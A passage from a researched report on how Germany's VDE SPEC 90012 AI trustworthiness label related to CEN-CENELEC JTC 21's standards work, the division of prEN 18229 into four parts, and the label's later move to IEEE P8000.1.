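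The French side had its own methods. Mattioli, Sohier and colleagues, from Thales, Valeo and other organisations, worked on assessing trustworthiness through attributes such as accuracy, robustness and explainability. The JTC 21 proposal also gives a prominent place to the operational design domain, which defines where a system is supposed to operate. Either side could have supplied this idea. Engineers who build aircraft and cars have good reason to define that domain precisely, and Hauschke and Hildebrandt had included the term in their glossary, taken from an American safety standard for autonomous products.

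A white paper by the testing and certification company SGS (2024) lists VDE SPEC 90012 among "several competing frameworks" for evaluating trustworthy AI. The others include an audit catalogue from the German research organisation Fraunhofer, a self-assessment list published by the European Commission, and capAI, a procedure for showing compliance with the AI Act. The list does not show what JTC 21 used, but it makes a hierarchy of requirements and checks look much less distinctive than it would if VDE's framework were the only one.

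The evidence fits a mixed origin best. The top level probably came from ISO's terminology, while the VCIO model is the most likely source of the title and the observables. The joint work with Confiance.ai may have shaped the rest, including the focus on products. This is an inference from the wording and timing, since no participant published an account of how the proposal was written.

### Who has assessed the influence

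The statements that link the specification to JTC 21 all come from people involved in the standards work. Paul and Wazir belonged to a national mirror committee, and Hallensleben led the specification project while chairing JTC 21. In the October 2022 announcement, he called the label "a practical approach from a German perspective" and said he wanted to integrate it with French and ultimately European work. He had an interest in the success of this plan.

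No independent study of the specification's influence on the committee appears to exist. The Commission's Joint Research Centre published a related study in May 2023. *Analysis of the preliminary AI standardisation work plan in support of the AI Act* (Soler Garrido, Fano Yela and colleagues, 2023) compared the standards under consideration at JTC 21 with the requirements of the law. It found that international standards already covered the requirements in part, and that the committee planned to fill many of the remaining gaps with its own European standards. Its summary does not assess the characterisation project separately. The study supports the case for European standards of this kind, but it examined what the standards would cover and did not trace the origin of their ideas.

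Gornet's thesis comes closest to an outside history of the committee. She describes VDE SPEC 90012 in a few sentences, as a professional association's own framework, alongside the IEEE's ethics standards. She discusses JTC 21 separately and does not connect it to the VDE document. But she observes that documents from outside the official bodies can influence harmonised standards if they become established on the market and shape the state of the art.

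Gornet's interviews also suggest why a graded scheme would have struggled to win support in the committee, whatever its origin. One expert remembered colleagues objecting to the first proposals for ethical standards as "too normative", because a standard cannot decide what is good or wrong. Another said that industry representatives kept metrics out of standards by arguing that the field was not mature enough. Neither was speaking specifically about the characterisation project. Gornet's account mentions no link to VDE, but this is only weak evidence against one, since by the time of her interviews the experts were occupied with the later framework standard.

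## 2024 to 2026: the standard is divided and the label continues elsewhere

In early 2024 JTC 21 turned its characterisation proposal into a broader "trustworthiness framework", which it later divided into four standards. None of their scopes mentions grades. VDE and its partners kept developing the graded label outside the committee.

### A new name and a new scope

The characterisation project appears to have been renamed the framework. Portail Qualité's list of CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 projects included characterisation and no framework in July 2023, but by April 2024 the framework had taken its place. However, the JTC 21 Task Group Inclusiveness still listed characterisation as a current topic in the newsletter that announced the ballot on the framework, open until 23 January 2024, which could suggest two separate projects.

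JTC 21 most likely kept the registered characterisation project and voted on a new title and scope for it. Portail Qualité's April 2024 list links the framework to CEN project 76986 and a checklist for AI risks to project 76987. The checklist was already on the July 2023 list, so if CEN numbers projects in the order it registers them, project 76986 also existed by then. Characterisation is the only project on the July 2023 list with a matching subject.

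The new scope kept little of the VCIO model. According to *AI trustworthiness framework*, the project record from the German standards body DIN, the framework would define terms, set high-level requirements for every sector and offer a method for adapting them to particular stakeholders, industries or uses. The method resembles the earlier plan to let providers select criteria to suit the context, but the scope no longer mentions criteria or observables.

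The framework's legal role grew at the same time. In January 2024 the Task Group expected it to complement the standards that would give a presumption of conformity, but later it was supposed to give that presumption itself. *Contribute robustness and accuracy requirements*, a call for experts on the website of StandICT.eu, an EU programme that funds standardisation work, lists five of the Commission's ten requests that the framework would answer: logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness.

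By September 2024, JTC 21 had declined to develop its standards on trustworthiness and risk management jointly with ISO/IEC. The CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 Task Group Inclusiveness gave the "specificities of the European context" as the reason. This may refer to a difference that the Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) described in its 2024 brief *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*: international standards tend to protect the objectives of organisations that use AI, whereas the AI Act protects the health, safety and fundamental rights of individuals. The earlier characterisation proposal had still included a plan to align its list of characteristics with international standards.

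JTC 21 circulated a working draft to national experts on 12 November 2024 and gave them four weeks to comment. A contributor to the draft described it in StandICT.eu's *Provide comments on WD prEN AI Trustworthiness Framework* (2024) as an entry point to more detailed standards on subjects such as data quality and cybersecurity. In February 2025 the committee sent early versions of six standards to the Commission. By April, according to the CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 Task Group Inclusiveness, the Commission had returned preliminary assessments of five, including the framework, and the working groups were revising their texts in response.

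### From one standard to four parts

The division began soon afterwards. DIN gives 15 May 2025 as the start date of a separate Part 2, on accuracy and robustness. JTC 21 had scheduled a plenary meeting in Stavanger to end that day, so it probably approved the division there. Part 1 kept logging, transparency and human oversight. At first the scope of Part 2 still included the method for fitting requirements to a context.

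By November 2025 the committee had approved shorter scopes for both parts, according to the CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 Task Group Inclusiveness. The new scopes cover "terminology, concepts, requirements, and guidance", are not specific to any sector, and no longer include the method. JTC 21 was under pressure to finish by then. In October the Technical Board of CEN and CENELEC had asked it to set up small groups to complete six of the most delayed drafts. The Board also allowed JTC 21 to skip the final vote on a standard if the public enquiry vote was positive. Some experts in the working groups objected. A general method for every sector would have been hard to finish on this schedule, which may be why the committee dropped it.

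The standard was later divided further. In early 2026 the working group sent its version of Part 1 to the Commission and was about to send Part 2, according to a February report by the CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 Task Group Inclusiveness. In March the Serbian standards institute (ISS) registered a third part, listed in its *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) as "Transparency and human oversight". By July transparency and human oversight each had a separate part.

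The current title of Part 2 is "Transparency", although DIN still lists it under an old one, "Accuracy and robustness". The abstract on DIN's page describes a standard on transparency, and DIN registered accuracy as Part 4 in August. StandICT.eu and Portail Qualité's data sheet *AI ACT and Standardization* (July 2026) both use the current title. DIN also still lists the old scope of Part 1, including the method for context, although the draft has the new scope.

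| Part of prEN 18229 | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| 1: Logging | Entered public enquiry on 28 May 2026. CEN plans publication for 30 May 2027 |
| 2: Transparency | DIN lists a draft edition dated January 2027 |
| 3: Human oversight | DIN published the draft on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 7 October |
| 4: Accuracy | DIN dates the project's start to 4 August 2026 and lists no draft |

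DIN published the September edition of Part 3 in early August, so the January edition of Part 2 should be open for comment from about December. Part 1 reached its enquiry more than fifteen months later than CEN had scheduled. No part can give a presumption of conformity until CEN and CENELEC have published it and the Official Journal has cited it. None of the four titles covers robustness, although the Commission also requested a standard on that.

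JTC 21 has moved other subjects of the VCIO model into standards outside this series. The draft prEN 18283 covers bias, and prEN 18287 covers the environmental impact of AI. Many of the organisational questions fall under EN 18286, on quality management systems. National bodies rejected the draft of EN 18286 in January 2026 and sent 1,288 comments, but JTC 21 had published the standard by July. A planned technical report will explain how all these standards fit together, as the framework was meant to do in 2024.

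### What the draft on logging requires

The sample of Part 1 of CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* includes the full table of contents, the definitions and the first requirements. The draft does not define trustworthiness. The sample contains no observables or grades, and it uses "criteria" only in its ordinary sense, for the rules that determine which events a system logs.

It mainly requires AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their life cycle. The logs must help people monitor a system once it is on the market and identify situations in which it could become dangerous. Systems that identify people remotely from biometric data must meet additional requirements, such as recording which reference database was used and who reviewed a match.

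Providers must also determine how much traceability is appropriate for the system's intended purpose by answering questions about the hazardous situations they have identified. One question is whether the harm could be irreversible. If it could, the provider must keep the logs until the harm and its cause can be identified.

These questions look a little like VCIO indicators, but the answers have a different effect. In VDE SPEC 90012, an answer raises or lowers the system's letter rating, while in the draft it determines which further requirements the provider must meet. This is closer to the risk matrix of 2020, in which greater potential harm led to stricter requirements. Nothing in the draft suggests that the idea came from the matrix, and product safety law has long worked this way.

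The draft therefore still fits requirements to their context, although its scope no longer mentions a method for doing so. The rule applies only to logging and depends on the risk of harm. The earlier method was meant to work for all aspects of trustworthiness and for different stakeholders and uses.

The draft also follows the JRC brief closely. The JRC thought a standard for all sectors could not list every event that every system should log. It recommended a minimum set of information and clear rules for choosing the rest. The draft has one section on how to identify events and another on the events to log, including those that indicate a substantial modification of the system.

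### Why grades fit poorly with legal conformity

A harmonised standard must set out what a provider has to do to satisfy the law. The JRC wrote that documents containing only guidance and recommendations cannot give a presumption of conformity. The requirements must be clear enough for others to verify and must state what providers have to observe when assessing compliance. VDE SPEC 90012 provides a way to rate a system but leaves others to decide what rating is required.

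Requiring a minimum grade, such as a B for every value, would not solve the problem under VDE's scoring rules, because good grades on some indicators can offset a complete failure on another. Reliability has eight indicators for the system's design and two for its operation. Suppose a system gets a G on one design indicator and an A on the other nine indicators. With A counted as 0 and G as 6, the design criterion averages 6 / 8 = 0.75, which rounds to 1, a B. The operation criterion gets an A. Reliability then averages (1 + 0) / 2 = 0.5, which also rounds to 1, so the system passes with a B. The AI Act does not allow such offsetting, because a high-risk system has to meet each of the requirements that apply to it.

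The minimum requirements that the AI Ethics Impact Group recommended in 2020 would fit the law better than averages, but the same minimum would rarely suit every product. The JRC doubted, for example, that a standard could prescribe accuracy metrics and thresholds for every high-risk system. It wanted the standard to ensure that the provider's own choices are demonstrably appropriate. The risk matrix would have helped regulators vary the minimum. The 2022 specification lacked the matrix and used averages in place of most minimum requirements, so it was further than the 2020 report from what a harmonised standard needs.

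Even with good thresholds, the grades above them would have no legal effect, because providers graded A and B would have the same presumption of conformity. The committee has to agree on every sentence, so it has little reason to define seven levels when the law requires only one boundary.

The label's voluntary status is a smaller obstacle, since harmonised standards are voluntary too, and providers may show in other ways that they comply with the Act. But a provider can follow VDE SPEC 90012 correctly and still publish a poor grade, whereas it has to meet a harmonised standard's requirements to gain the presumption of conformity.

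VDE answered that one description could serve both purposes. Hauschke and Hildebrandt meant it for consumers, companies and government organisations, who could each use it to define their own requirements. In his July 2023 lecture, Hallensleben said the benefits of a standardised label included easier compliance with regulation, "positive differentiation in the marketplace" and less bureaucracy.

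A provider that has documented where its data came from can use the same documents for the label and for an authority. But it needs two different judgements on that evidence, one on whether the product is acceptable and one on how it compares with others. The EU's rules for household appliances separate the two. Ecodesign rules set the minimum efficiency a refrigerator must meet to be sold, and the energy label ranks the refrigerators that pass. An AI label could work the same way alongside the AI Act, but it would need its own standard.

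JTC 21 cannot start such a project at present. On 30 September 2025 the Technical Board postponed all new proposals that do not directly serve the Commission's request, even those the market needs, according to the CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 Task Group Inclusiveness. The pause lasts until the public enquiry on the requested standards is complete.

### The label moves to the IEEE

VDE and Confiance.ai wanted a joint label by 2023. In VDE's *Franco-German alliance develops label for trustworthy artificial intelligence (AI)* (2022), Hallensleben predicted that only products with the label would ultimately succeed in the market worldwide. According to the press release, the German work was already contributing to European standardisation and guiding the future harmonised standards.

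By November 2024 the partners had a text on which to base the label, Joint Specification V1.0. It combined VDE SPEC 90012 with CertifAIEd, the AI ethics certification programme of the engineering association IEEE, and with the framework of the French association Positive AI. The fourth partner was IRT SystemX, the research institute that coordinated Confiance.ai. IEEE SA's *IEEE Standards Association Announces Joint Specification V1.0* (2024) called the specification a foundation for an AI Trust Label and invited companies and policymakers to help develop it.

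The announcement does not mention the AI Trust Alliance, which was to manage the label under Hallensleben's 2023 plan. The IEEE instead wanted to spread the label by expanding CertifAIEd, which had 167 authorised assessors in 28 countries. This gave the label a certification network that VDE's specification had lacked, but it also meant the label was no longer mainly a German or European project.

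The specification kept the central idea of the 2020 model, a separate grade for each value instead of a single pass or fail. Its six principles cover human oversight, robustness and safety, privacy, transparency, fairness, and the well-being of society and the environment.

Human oversight now has its own grade, which it lacked in 2020 and 2022. The environment appears in a heading again; VDE had placed it under fairness. The list matches six of the seven requirements in the 2019 ethics guidelines of the Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI and omits only accountability. By adopting a list with a known origin, the partners answered the objection by Corrêa and colleagues that the source of VDE's values was unclear.

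The partners gave the specification to the IEEE's P8000 working group, which is turning it into a standard, P8000.1. The new version restores the score for accountability, so a system now receives seven scores. IEEE SA's *IEEE 8000 Working Group* describes a method for both high-risk and other AI systems, intended as the basis for a rating service and a certification programme. The working group approved the first draft on 22 April 2026, and the IEEE renewed the project's authorisation on 4 June. The IEEE has not yet published the standard.

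The VCIO model's vocabulary is still visible. The authorisation of September 2025 described "indicators for each principle", and the current description refers to criteria and scores. P8000.1 would also let assessors select the criteria that fit a region's norms, laws and cultural values. JTC 21's characterisation proposal similarly based the selection on the product's context.

As in that proposal, selecting criteria would make products harder to compare. The IEEE could reduce the problem by printing the selected criteria next to the scores, but this would make the label harder to read at a glance.

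The scoring will also account for how the principles depend on each other. In VDE SPEC 90012, the grade for one value does not affect the grade for another. Linking the grades could prevent a system from scoring well on human oversight when its overseers cannot understand its output. It could also make the scores harder to explain, since a change in one grade might alter several others.

### What is in use in 2026

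The Joint Specification has had one known user in Germany. According to IEEE SA, MISSION KI, a national initiative for AI and the data economy, used it in developing its own quality and testing standards. The IEEE has an interest in showing demand for its work, but the statement is plausible because VDE was involved in both projects. VDE's *MISSION KI* lists PwC Germany, TÜV AI.Lab, the AI Quality & Testing Hub and the Fraunhofer institute IAIS as partners in writing the standard.

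MISSION KI's standard is voluntary and covers low-risk AI. These systems do not have to meet the Act's requirements for high-risk AI, so there is no legal threshold that a rating could conflict with. A provider can use the rating to show customers that its product is good. VDE's consortium had designed the approach for products that need particularly high trust. MISSION KI instead applies it to low-risk products, whose buyers have less legal protection but also less reason to demand a rating.

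The VCIO model also inspired the way REBAR (2026), a test method for autonomous systems, breaks down principles.

VDE still offers version 1.0 of its specification, from 2022, free of charge. Its 2026 overview of AI services also includes the MISSION KI standard, with a testing portal, and a quality seal from AIQ, which audits AI systems independently. The overview does not include the AI Trust Label.

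ISO and the IEC have their own project on "trustworthiness fact labels", ISO/IEC 42117. It was still at the preliminary stage in November 2025, when the CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 Task Group Inclusiveness listed it as a new project. The name recalls Hallensleben's description of the label as a short datasheet attached to a product, but the listing does not include the idea's origin.

Neither VDE nor the IEEE names a product that carries the AI Trust Label. In 2024 the IEEE still called the label "upcoming", and in 2026 it said that P8000.1 would make the rating service possible. The label is therefore unlikely to be on any product on the market, more than six years after the AI Ethics Impact Group proposed it.
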